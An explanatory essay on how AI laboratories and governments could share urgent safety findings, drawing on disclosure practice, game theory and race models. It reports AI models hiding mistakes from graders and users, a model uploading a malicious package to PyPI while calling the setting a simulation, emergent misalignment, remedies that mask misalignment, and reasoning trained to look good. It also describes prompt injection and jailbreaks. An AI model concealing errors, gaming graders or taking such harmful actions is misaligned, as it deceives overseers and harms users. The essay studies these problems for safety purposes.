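# Sharing urgent AGI safety findings between laboratories and countries

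## What is an AI safety finding, and who needs to hear of it?

An AI safety finding is any result that changes what others should believe or do about the safety of AI systems. AI companies, academic researchers, government testers and ordinary users all make such findings. Many findings concern more than one company, because the leading developers train their models in similar ways. Some lose much of their value within days. Sharing findings quickly between competing laboratories, and between countries that distrust one another, is a problem of AI governance. Computer security, aviation and public health faced similar problems earlier.

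Suppose a laboratory discovers that a common training step, which rewards a model whenever an automatic grader approves its work, teaches models to hide their mistakes, at first from the grader and later from users. Three rival laboratories use the same step. Their models probably hide mistakes too, but outsiders cannot easily check because the training records are private. The laboratory does not know how to fix the problem. It could keep quiet, tell its rivals privately, brief a government or publish, and its choice affects who learns of the problem.

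Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI slightly differently in its Charter, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. Misalignment is when a model pursues goals or uses methods that its developers did not intend, and the hidden mistakes in the example would count. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards exist to prevent. Jailbreaks require someone who is trying to misuse the model, but a misaligned model can do harm even when its user doesn't intend any.

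### Six kinds of finding

A flaw is a weakness that someone could exploit or trigger by accident, whether or not anyone has done so yet. Jailbreaks are the familiar example, and some of them work on many companies' models. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve systems for reporting AI problems and found that the organisations receiving reports do not pass them on by default. Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on many companies' models therefore has to report it to each company separately, using forms that range from 7 to 20 fields across Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

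An incident is an event that has caused harm, loss or a breach of policy, while a near miss could have caused serious harm but did not. Anthropic has described an incident in which its model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. The model's written reasoning repeatedly described the setting as a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was the real internet. If a filter had stopped the upload, the event would have been a near miss, and other developers could have learned almost as much from it.

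A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause large-scale harm, even if the model has shown it only in a test. A model can have one while working exactly as its developers hoped. In April 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too capable for a general release and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

The other kinds are evidence of misalignment, protective techniques and negative results, and a single line of research has produced all three. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure computer code, and found that the models then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. One protective technique, inoculation prompting, adds a statement to the training data that the bad behaviour is acceptable in this exercise, so that the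 model is less likely to carry it over elsewhere. A negative result is evidence that a test or a remedy does not work as people had supposed. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reported one, showing that inoculation prompting and two other remedies can hide the misalignment instead of removing it. Negative results are easy to leave unpublished, but at least one frontier developer had a practical reason to want this one promptly, because Anthropic had already used inoculation prompting in training its production models.

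### Who can act, and how soon

A finding has up to six audiences, and each can do something the others cannot. The developer can change its model or withdraw it. Other developers can examine their own models, which nobody else can do as thoroughly. The developer's home government can warn hospitals and power companies, and may be able to compel action. Many governments now have an AI safety institute, a body that tests advanced AI and studies its risks. Other governments have citizens who use the same models, but they usually have little power over the company. Vetted researchers, outsiders whom a developer or government has checked and trusts with sensitive material, can reproduce a result and look for remedies. The public can stop relying on a system and demand a fix.

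| Kind of finding | Who can act first | Who else has a use for it | How soon (roughly) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw | The developer of the affected model | Developers whose models share the flaw; vetted researchers; the public, usually after a fix | Days for a filter, months for retraining |
| Incident or near miss | The developer and the operators of the systems involved | The home government; other governments with victims; other developers | Hours for a live incident, weeks for the lessons of a near miss |
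| Dangerous capability | The developer, by delaying or limiting release | Governments and defenders at home and abroad; developers close to the same level | Before release, or before a rival reaches the same level |
| Evidence of misalignment | Every developer that uses the same method | Vetted researchers; governments that rely on the models; the public | Days to start checking; no known time for a cure |
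| Protective technique | Other developers | Researchers everywhere; governments that set standards | In time for the next training run |
| Negative result | Anyone relying on the failed test or remedy | Vetted researchers; the public, if companies have cited the test as reassurance | Before the next decision that rests on it |

Different kinds of findings are urgent for different reasons. A live incident is urgent because damage is spreading. The hidden-mistakes fault is urgent because each week that the rivals do not know about it, they may train another model with the same step or give an existing one more responsibility.

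*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed one way of matching information to audiences. Developers would share details of current and upcoming training runs only with governments. They would share evidence about risks, harms and safeguards with governments, independent experts and other developers, but a developer would receive this evidence only if it contributed its own. Governments would need the ability to keep secrets and to understand what they receive, the legal power to respond, and enough independence to respond impartially. Few governments met all four conditions when the proposal appeared, and Kolt and colleagues acknowledged that building this capacity would take significant time and talent.

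They also conceded that the two classes of information overlap. A good alignment technique, which gets a model to do what its developers intend, is a safeguard, but it also makes the model more useful, so it is unclear whether rivals should receive it. This is less of a problem in the hidden-mistakes case, because the training step that the laboratory must describe to explain the fault is one its rivals already use.

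### When there is nothing to patch

Traditional software flaws can usually be fixed. In SQL injection, for example, an attacker types a database command into a field meant for text such as a surname, and the database runs it. The known fix is to send the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that it never treats the text as a command. This fix works everywhere, and applying it closes the hole.

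Language models have a similar-looking flaw called prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email and a model that reads it follows them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned against treating the two flaws as alike, because a language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. Developers can train a model to favour some text over other text, but this only lowers the risk. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, quoted the centre's conclusion that there is "a good chance prompt injection will never be properly mitigated". Designers can still limit the damage by restricting the model's permissions.

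Even confirming a flaw is harder in a model. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) gives the example of a spam filter. Everyone expects it to miss some messages, so a report of one missed message is worth little, and a report of thousands may only call for more training data. A report of a repeatable way to get past the filter is worth more. Cattell and colleagues note that if a model does have a real flaw, the developer may have to retrain it, change its architecture or redefine what it is for.

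Misalignment is worse still, because a remedy can appear to work when it hasn't. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by mixing insecure code into otherwise harmless training data for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. On standard test questions, the resulting models gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mix. The researchers then asked the same questions but told the models to format their answers as Python code, which resembled the insecure part of the training data. With only 20% insecure code in the mix, 22.3% of the answers were misaligned. Further training on 10,000 examples of good behaviour did not remove the effect. Inoculation prompting also left triggers, since an instruction worded like the inoculation statement could set off the bad behaviour even when it meant the opposite.

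These experiments were small and artificial, and the remedies did reduce the problem. Inoculation prompting worked better when the training data came from the model itself or included written reasoning, which is closer to how frontier developers use it. Still, a developer that received this finding could not have fixed its models the same day. It could have retested them with questions that resemble the suspect parts of their training data, so the test may be the most useful part of a misalignment finding to send.

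Something close to the hidden-mistakes case has happened. Developers often inspect a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, for signs of trouble. If training rewards that reasoning as well as the answer, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good, and the inspection loses its value. Redwood Research, in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, drew attention to Anthropic's report that a technical error had exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward. The error went unnoticed for a long time and affected Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. It does not prove that any of these models learned to conceal anything, but it gives every developer with a similar training system a reason to check its own.

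### Sharing, reporting and response

People often use "sharing" and "reporting" interchangeably. In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum argued in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* that this confusion leads to badly designed rules. The Forum is an industry body that runs an exchange of safety information among its members, which include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

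In the Forum's scheme, information sharing is continuous and usually voluntary. Companies, researchers and governments exchange knowledge to learn and to prevent harm. Incident reporting begins after a defined event and has a deadline. A company normally reports to an authority, which gives the authority oversight. Incident response happens in real time, as the developer's own teams contain the damage and recover from it, with outside help if they need it. The direction in which information flows during a response depends on the case.

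The Forum wants companies to share near misses and weaker warning signs mostly on a voluntary basis. It fears that broad legal duties would overwhelm regulators with trivial reports, and that companies would tell one another less if doing so triggered a duty to report. Both worries are reasonable, though they come from the companies that would bear the duties. The hidden-mistakes case shows a weakness of this scheme. No event has occurred, so there may be nothing to report, and there is no damage yet to contain. Three rivals need the finding within days, but they would get it only if the laboratory chose to send it.

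Coordinated disclosure means first telling the people who can fix a problem, then telling the public after an agreed period. An embargo is that agreed period, during which only the people working on a remedy know of the finding. In computer security, it commonly ends when the patch is ready. If no patch is expected soon, the parties would need to choose another end date, perhaps based on how long rivals need to test their own models.

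A clearinghouse is a neutral body that receives findings, checks them and passes them to everyone affected. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a version with subscriptions, in which Meta might receive every report tagged with its Llama 3.3 model. A safe harbor is a promise, in law or contract, not to punish people who report in good faith. It matters most to outside testers, who may have to break a company's terms of use to find a flaw. Employees need protection too, and a policy OpenAI (2026) published in January covers those who raise concerns about AI safety.

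### How the idea developed

The debate began with whether AI research should be open at all. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, noted that the AI safety community disagreed on this, with many people afraid of concentrating the power to build AGI in a few hands. In 2017 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, considered different kinds of openness separately. He argued that publishing source code and scientific ideas could make the race between developers closer and leave the leader less able to slow down for safety. But openness about safety techniques "seems unambiguously good", he wrote, provided that it does not give away too much else. He suspected that outsiders would help more with safety than with performance, since it is easier to fool oneself about whether a system is safe than about whether it works. In a footnote, he raised the possibility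 of a trusted neutral third party to monitor progress at different organisations and help them coordinate.

A year later, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) drew on computer security practices in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They asked whether AI needed its own procedures for reporting vulnerabilities in confidence, whether researchers should sometimes delay publication, and whether trusted organisations could share certain results only among themselves. They also warned companies against using fear of misuse as an excuse for commercial secrecy.

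OpenAI's Charter, from the same year, tried to separate the two kinds of openness. The company expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing, "while increasing the importance of sharing safety, policy, and standards research". This sentence is a forecast, though people often cite it as a promise to keep sharing safety work. Earlier in the Charter, OpenAI makes a firmer commitment to drive the broad adoption of safety research across the field. *Our principles*, a newer statement by OpenAI's chief executive (Altman, 2026), does not repeat the line about sharing. In it, Altman expects periods when the company will have to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further.

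Governments took up the subject in November 2023 at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks of frontier AI and to support an international research network. According to the chair's statement from the UK Government, they also welcomed a British plan for a first "State of the Science" report. British ministers told Parliament that they had launched the world's first AI Safety Institute, to test models and study their risks in partnership with other countries. The Declaration does not commit any country to warn others of an urgent finding.

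## Why would researchers share an urgent finding, even with rivals?

A laboratory that makes an urgent finding can often decide whether to tell its rivals. The laboratory loses something by telling them, but a rival's accident could hurt it too.

Suppose laboratory A has a finding that would reduce the chance of laboratory B's system causing a disaster from 5% to 3%. A would lose 100 units in the disaster, however it measures its losses, and would lose 1 unit by sharing the finding, through staff time, legal advice and lost advantage. Sharing lowers A's expected loss from the disaster from 5 units to 3. That reduction is larger than the 1 unit A loses by sharing, so A shares the finding. A doesn't have to care about B to do this, because B's disaster would hurt A as well.

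B might feel safer once it has the finding and take more risk, for example by skipping a round of tests to release its system sooner. If the chance of disaster then falls only to 4.5%, A gains 0.5 from sharing but loses 1, so it stays silent. Yet if the disaster would hurt ten parties equally, including A, sharing would bring them a combined gain of 5, against A's loss of 1.

Private incentives therefore produce too little sharing, because A bears the whole loss and gets a tenth of the benefit. A selfish A shares a finding only if doing so cuts the chance of disaster by more than one percentage point. For the ten parties together, sharing is worthwhile if the cut is more than a tenth of a point. People can also respond to a gain in safety by moving faster, a reaction known as risk compensation. In the example, B gave up three-quarters of its safety gain this way. If it had given up less than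 half, A would still have shared. These numbers are illustrative, and a real laboratory would have to guess all of them.

### When the same rivals will meet again

Frontier developers face the same few rivals year after year, which gives them another reason to share. In *Cooperation Between Competing Firms*, von Hippel (1986) examined the trading of know-how between firms as a Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each player does better by withholding, whatever the other does, but both do better if both share than if both withhold. Selfish players who meet only once will withhold, but they may share if they expect to meet again.

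Suppose that in each round A and B both make a finding that the other could use. Receiving a finding is worth g, and giving one costs c, which is less than g. If both share, each gains g − c in every round. If A takes B's finding and keeps back its own, A gains g once, but B then stops sharing for good. Let w be the weight, between 0 and 1, that each side gives to the next round compared with the present one. Sharing in every round is worth (g − c)/(1 − w) in total, and withholding is worth g. Mutual sharing therefore holds when

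(g − c)/(1 − w) ≥ g, which simplifies to w ≥ c/g.

Suppose each side gains 2 by receiving a finding and loses 1 by giving one. Sharing is then in each side's interest only if it cares about the next round at least half as much as this one.

A laboratory gives the future little weight if it is impatient or doubts there will be a next round. A company that expects someone to build AGI within a year and keep a lasting lead has little reason to earn favours for the year after. It may also lose more by sharing then, since a small advantage can decide a race that is nearly over. If both sides knew which round was the last, neither would share in it. Neither would then have anything to lose by withholding in the round before, and the same reasoning would rule out sharing in every earlier round. Because these decisions depend on what the laboratories believe, a widespread conviction that AGI is close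 could end sharing even if the race had years to run.

B's accidents can also harm A, which gives A a reason to share even if there is no next round. In the case where B takes more risk, A loses 1 by sharing but gets 0.5 back, for a net loss of 0.5. If each of B's findings is worth 2 to A, A needs to give the next round a weight of only a quarter, instead of the half it would need without this exposure.

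The condition also assumes that each side notices when the other holds back. This is doubtful for safety findings, because a laboratory that hears nothing from a rival cannot easily tell whether the rival has found nothing or kept quiet.

Researchers might share a finding in exchange for a rival's restraint instead of another finding. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses a pact in which the leader in a technology race shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. Under some conditions, both sides keep such a pact out of self-interest.

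### What the race models add

So far B has been free to take more risk, but we have given no reason why it would. Published models of technology races supply one. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the enmity between them. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

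Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. More enmity always made a disaster likelier, and more teams usually did. Less obviously, so did more information about capabilities. When the maximum capability is 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Race | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
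|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows nothing about its position cannot tell whether a shortcut would win the race or merely add danger. A leader that can see a rival close behind has a stronger motive to take the shortcut. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.25, the leader sets its safety at 0.25 and accepts a 75% chance of disaster, because if it were any more careful, the runner-up would gain by cutting corners to overtake it. But when enmity is weaker and capabilities matter less, teams that know every team's strength can be safer than teams that know only their own.

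In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. Two states compete, with the same trade-off between safety and performance, but the better performer is only more likely to win. The size of its advantage depends on what they call the decisiveness of the race. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning at a decisiveness of 1, 65% at 6 and 88% at 20. Risk generally rises with decisiveness, because sacrificing safety for performance then improves a state's chances more. In their main numerical example, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge up to a decisiveness of about 6, and more dangerous above it. They expect decisiveness to be low early in a race or in a new field, and high near the end.

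Emery-Xu and his co-authors illustrate both effects with cases from the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, so the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961, when it learned of the mistake, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Honest disclosure might have prevented that race. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, was a public display by a close rival, and it set off the Space Race. They chose these cases to show how their model works, so the cases are weak evidence that it is right.

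Neither model is about safety findings, but a safety finding can reveal capabilities. If one laboratory warns that a fault appears only in training runs above a certain size, its rivals learn that it has done runs of that size. A laboratory in a close and bitter race therefore has a reason to leave out such details or say nothing. Because the models don't let competitors choose what to reveal, they show what might follow from openness but not whether anyone would choose it.

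Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that safety is undersupplied when either the winner's or the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster. Each side invests less in safety because part of the benefit goes to its rival. AI fits this version of the model better than the basic one, since several companies deploy powerful AI systems at the same time.

### When a safer technology makes a race more dangerous

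In the worked example, B's extra risk-taking cancelled most of the benefit of A's finding, but it could also outweigh that benefit. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a technology over time. In each period a state can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, once it knows enough, use a weaker version that it understands better. More powerful versions are more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster. A state that reaches the third and highest level of knowledge can use the technology without any danger. For both states, a disaster is worse than losing the race.

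In one of their examples, enmity is fairly low (0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1) and one state is ahead. If the most powerful version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster each time a state uses it, both states hold off, and if the other catches up, they use only the weaker version. If the chance is below about 17%, both use the most powerful version they have at every stage. A safety advance that cut the risk from just over 20% to just under 17% would therefore make an eventual disaster more likely. Further advances would then reduce the danger, because both states would already be using the most powerful version they have.

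Making a dangerous technology safer is, unexpectedly, more likely to help when rivals are bitter enemies, because they are more willing to use their most dangerous technology anyway. By this reasoning, a partial remedy could do more good for a hostile rival already taking every risk than for a friendlier one still holding back. Stafford and colleagues suggest that it is sometimes better to wait until the work reduces the risk substantially, or to study how to make a weaker version safe enough that states choose it instead. They don't conclude that researchers should keep safety work secret.

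How far this applies depends on the finding. The states in the model already know the odds of a disaster, so the model fits remedies better than warnings. In the hidden-mistakes case, the rivals don't know that they have a problem. A warning would show them that their systems are more dangerous than they thought, which is a reason to slow down. Risk compensation is a bigger worry if A sends a filter that catches half of the hidden mistakes and B takes the problem as solved. (A finding can also harm the public directly, by helping people who want to misuse it, and that danger needs separate treatment.)

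### Engineers and scientists who help their competitors

People in competitive industries do share secrets with rivals. The best-documented case in *Cooperation Between Rivals* (von Hippel, 1988) is the American minimills, small steel plants that melt scrap. The study covered the four largest firms, six others picked at random, and Quanex, which people in the industry had named as an exception. Managers at all ten other firms said they routinely traded private know-how, sometimes with direct competitors. Some firms had trained a competitor's workers for free or sent their own staff to help set up unfamiliar equipment.

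The engineers followed rules much like those of the repeated game. An engineer with a problem would telephone someone suitable at another firm. That person would help if the caller seemed likely to be useful later, and if the information was useful but not vital to their own firm's position. Nobody kept count of favors, but people who received help felt a strong obligation to return it. A manager at Bayou Steel said that exchange "must be reciprocal". Quanex did not trade, because it thought it had nothing to learn from the others, so for Quanex g was close to zero.

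One steel minimill had worked out how to roll a shape that no other minimill could make, and earned an extra $140 a ton from it for several years. Then its production staff explained the method to a competitor at a trade meeting, and its sales department was furious. The people who share a finding may work in a different part of the company from the people who bear the cost.

von Hippel could not check what managers told him about their trading, and his early interviews elsewhere gave a mixed picture. Trading seemed widespread among aerospace firms, but rare or absent among makers of powdered metal parts. The steel firms also traded ways to cut costs, where a rival's failure did them no harm. Safety findings have that extra motive in their favour. By the engineers' rule, A's researchers could reasonably explain the hidden-mistakes fault, but they would be slower to explain a private method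 of avoiding it if that method also made A's product better.

Academic scientists compete too, for publications and prizes more than for sales. *Specific and General Information Sharing Among Competing Academic Researchers* (Haeussler, Jiang and colleagues, 2013) used a survey of bioscientists in Germany and Britain to compare answering a colleague's private request for data, materials or a technique with presenting unpublished results in public. Scientists who saw more competition in their field shared less in both ways. Scientists without tenure were less willing to meet private requests, but no less willing to present in public.

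They explain the tenure result by arguing that a scientist who may soon leave academia is less likely to have a favour returned. They modelled a private request as a game with two rounds. The first scientist shares only if there is a high enough chance that the game will continue and that the other will then have something useful. The second scientist has no later round to consider, so he returns the favour only to avoid losing his reputation by breaking a norm. If the community has no such norm, neither scientist shares. This suggests that norms would matter most near the end of an AI race, when future favours are less likely. However, the survey shows only a correlation, and untenured scientists may differ from tenured ones in other ways.

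### Credit, reputation and conscience

Scientists also share because they want credit for their work. Presenting a partial result shows colleagues how far its author has got and can bring useful feedback. In the model by Haeussler and colleagues, whoever then solves the problem benefits from acknowledging the earlier contribution only if someone else is likely enough to notice its uncredited use. Safety researchers can earn credit in the same way by publishing a warning, but they get little for privately warning three rivals unless the recipients later say where the warning came from.

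A company that warns others about a fault may look responsible to customers, regulators and the researchers it hopes to hire, but it also has to admit that its own model had the fault. This admission does less harm to its reputation when the fault is common to the whole industry, because rivals cannot claim that their own models are free of it.

Concern for others can justify sharing even when self-interest falls well short of doing so. In the case where B takes more risk, A gains 0.5 and the nine other exposed parties together gain 4.5. If A gives their losses just over a ninth of the weight it gives its own, sharing is worth what A gives up. An earlier study by Haeussler found that belief in open science as a shared norm and the expectation of favours in return both mattered for sharing.

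*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey from the spring of 2023 in which 51 of the 92 experts invited rated 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do. About half of the respondents worked at companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and most of the others came from universities, think tanks and nonprofit organisations.

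In the survey, 49 of 51 respondents (96.1%) agreed that labs should report accidents and near misses to appropriate state actors and to other labs, 39 of them strongly. One disagreed and one didn't know. Similarly, 35 of 38 respondents supported sharing information about security threats and incidents across the industry, and nobody opposed it. But only 16 of 38 (42.1%) agreed that labs should notify other labs before deploying powerful models, the lowest level of agreement for any statement. Most of the rest were neutral or unsure, and five disagreed.

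The respondents were thus much more willing to support telling rivals about an accident than about a coming release. This fits the idea that people will share safety information if it reveals little about their plans, but the survey did not ask for reasons. Schuett and colleagues selected people already known for work on AGI safety and governance, and they suspected that the abstract wording raised agreement. The statement on accidents also covered both governments and rival companies, so some respondents may have been thinking mainly of governments. Above all, the respondents gave up nothing by agreeing that labs should report accidents. The researchers found no public statements about how far the companies were already reporting them.

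In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a report on a workshop that OpenAI organised with the University of California, Berkeley, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) observed that companies were often willing to publish safety research on testing models and tracing the origin of content, because they could do so without giving away research on performance. This reason applies more to tests than to alignment techniques, which are harder to separate from performance research, as Kolt and colleagues conceded.

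### Liability, a lost lead and the fear of being scooped

At a workshop alongside the 2023 survey, participants named several obstacles to good practice, including pressure to race, antitrust law and liability. On liability, they worried that a company's record of the risks it had identified and disclosed could become evidence in a lawsuit against it. Suppose A writes to its rivals that a training step teaches models to hide mistakes. If one of A's models later hides a mistake that injures someone, the victim's lawyers can use the letter to show that A knew of the danger.

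In the worked example, an expected legal cost of 1.5 would raise what A loses by sharing from 1 to 2.5. A would then stay silent even if B took no extra risk, because it would gain only 2 by sharing. Recipients may have the same fear and prefer not to hear of a fault that they would then have to fix or explain. But silence also carries legal risks, because A's internal records may show that it knew of the fault, and a court could judge a company harshly for telling nobody. Aviation authorities have tried to reduce the fear of legal consequences by offering pilots some immunity when they report their own errors. Nondisclosure agreements can also make it risky for employees to tell outsiders, even when they think their employer is wrong.

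The fear of losing a lead is partly commercial, but a laboratory may also believe that its lead protects everyone because it is more careful than its rivals. The race models support this belief only under some conditions. In the 2013 model, a leader with full information and a rival close behind cuts its safety, so helping the rival catch up adds danger. Stafford and colleagues found cases where helping reduces danger. If enmity is high and the laggard's less advanced technology already works fairly well, the laggard may gamble on using it at once. Catching up can make it more cautious, since it can then get the same performance more safely. A laboratory that stays silent to protect its lead is therefore making assumptions about its rivals' temperament and abilities, and it may know little about either. It should also consider how much of its lead the finding would give away, which may be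 very little if the fault lies in a method that everyone uses.

A researcher who warns three laboratories before publishing risks losing their lead, because the laboratories' staff gain time to reproduce the result, extend it and perhaps publish first. Haeussler and colleagues found that scientists shared less when patents mattered more to their reputation, and that the effect was stronger for public presentations than for private requests. They argued that journals could encourage sharing during research by taking the misuse of other people's ideas more seriously. For an urgent AI finding, a dated report lodged with a neutral party would serve a similar purpose, because the researcher could warn the laboratories at once and still prove later who had found the fault.

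## When can sharing a safety finding do harm?

Some safety findings would help people do harm, so a laboratory may withhold them to protect others. Laboratories also withhold findings when they fear a lawsuit or the loss of their lead.

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) introduced the usual term for this danger, defining an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. The information can be specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, or a general idea from which a capable person could work out the details. Drawing attention to a danger can also be hazardous, even if the facts are already public, because someone who wants to do damage has too many options to examine, and a warning about an especially potent one shortens the search.

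Publishing a jailbreak that works on several companies' models can do harm if none of them has a fix yet. Anyone can copy the exact wording. Without it, a skilled reader may still be able to recreate the jailbreak from an explanation of why it works, and even people who learn only that an unfixed flaw exists will know where to look. Telling the developers first avoids most of this harm if they can fix the flaw.

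A test method is harder to share safely. To learn whether a model has a dangerous skill, testers must get it to perform as well as it can, which may take special prompts, tools or extra training. Researchers call this elicitation. Other developers and AI safety institutes need the method to test their own models, but it would also help someone who wants to misuse the skill. Patching one model doesn't make the method harmless, because it may work on the next model too. A developer can at least publish the result and give the method only to people who run such tests.

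The third case is capability spillover, in which a safety technique also makes models more capable. Kolt and colleagues conceded that good alignment techniques do this. Sharing such a technique could do harm even if nobody misuses it, because it could speed up the arrival of systems that people cannot yet control. Bostrom calls this kind of risk a development hazard.

Bostrom's catalogue of information hazards also includes harm to a single firm, such as a competitor obtaining its intellectual property. A company can therefore correctly call its trade secrets an information hazard, but this does not give the public a reason to accept its silence. Bostrom also thought that the best response to an information hazard is often to ignore it, because the benefits of the information are so much larger than the harm.

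### When any one of ten groups can publish

Suppose ten groups hold the same harmful result. All of them want what is best for everyone, but each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that all ten stay silent is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one publishes is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%.

With twenty groups, the chance that the result gets out is 64%, even though each group is careful, because the most optimistic group decides for all of them.

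*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem after the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. In the paper's model, each agent's estimate of an action's value is the true value plus a random error, and an agent acts if its estimate is positive. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a lone agent wrongly acts about 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%.

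These figures assume that the errors are independent. Safety teams read the same papers and hire from the same places, so they probably make many of the same mistakes. In that case, the chance for the ten groups is between 5% and 40%.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest three kinds of remedy. One is for the groups to pool their evidence and reasoning, though they may not know of one another, and showing others the result may be the step in dispute. Another, for a group that cannot consult anyone, is to raise its own bar for acting by asking how good publication would look if every other group had judged it harmful. In one version of the model, a lone agent should act whenever it estimates the action's value to be above 0, but each of two agents should act only above 0.54, and each of four only above about 1.

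The remaining remedy is for a group to keep its own opinion but defer to others in how it acts. It can follow an existing law or custom, hold a vote, or guess how a vote would go. In the example, a majority vote would favour publication only if at least six of the ten groups were wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance of that is about three in a million.

By the same arithmetic, requiring everyone to agree can block a useful warning. If ten companies must all agree before a warning goes out, and each wrongly objects 5% of the time, the warning fails 40% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues call this spoiling, and compare it to the veto in the United Nations Security Council. A laboratory can also block a warning by saying nothing if no one else knows of the finding. In the hidden-mistakes case, only laboratory A knows of the fault, so it has no reason to fear that a less careful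 group will publish first. The greater danger is that A wrongly stays silent and nobody else can correct its decision.

Deference can do harm too. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the papers would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues raise this case against their own principle. They reply that people may remember successful unilateral acts better than failed ones, and that a fair vote might include outsiders. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online reply to their paper, objects that people invoke the curse especially when they want to stop someone else from acting.

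AI findings pose a further difficulty because the principle applies to agents who act for the common good, and a company may have other motives for not wanting a fault in its own model published. A researcher has less reason to defer to nine silent companies if the news would embarrass all nine.

### Does publication help attackers or defenders?

Publishing a flaw helps both people who would exploit it and people who would fix it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, describe what determines which side gains more. Attackers gain little if they would have found the knowledge anyway or lack the skill to use it. They gain most if they can apply a discovery but could not have made it themselves. Defenders gain if the news reaches people who can work on a solution, if a good solution exists, and if that solution is easy to spread.

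Software does well on these tests. Programmers can often write a complete fix within weeks, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, so keeping it secret protects users less than it seems to. Locks do worse, as a researcher's work showed in 2003, when he published a weakness in the master-key systems that many large buildings use. The only complete fix was to give up master keys, which would have meant changing the locks building by building. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, though he was following normal practice in his own field, computer security.

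Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI research was often more like the locks. For example, criminals had recently used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. That fraud exploits people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no software patch can fix. Software that detects fakes offers limited protection, because attackers can train their systems to evade it, and running it on every call would be expensive and intrusive. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases.

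They were writing about research that people could misuse, such as text generators. Safety findings are more varied, and the same tests give different answers for different kinds:

| Finding | What publication gives an attacker | What it gives defenders | Who probably gains more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak that a filter can stop | A working method until the filter is ready | A fix, and a warning to other developers | Defenders, if developers hear first |
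| Flaw with no complete fix | A method that may keep working | A reason to restrict what models can do | Unclear |
| Method of drawing out a dangerous skill | A way to get the skill from any model within reach | A better test | Attackers, unless only testers receive it |
| Evidence that a training step causes misalignment | Little, unless they train models themselves | A reason to check their own models | Defenders |
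| Proof that a safeguard does not work | Sometimes a way around it | A reason to stop relying on it | Usually defenders |

This sorting is rough, and a single report can belong in several rows. Where a report belongs also depends on how people access the model. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can add a filter for everyone at once, but it cannot recall a model once people have downloaded its weights, the numbers that training produces.

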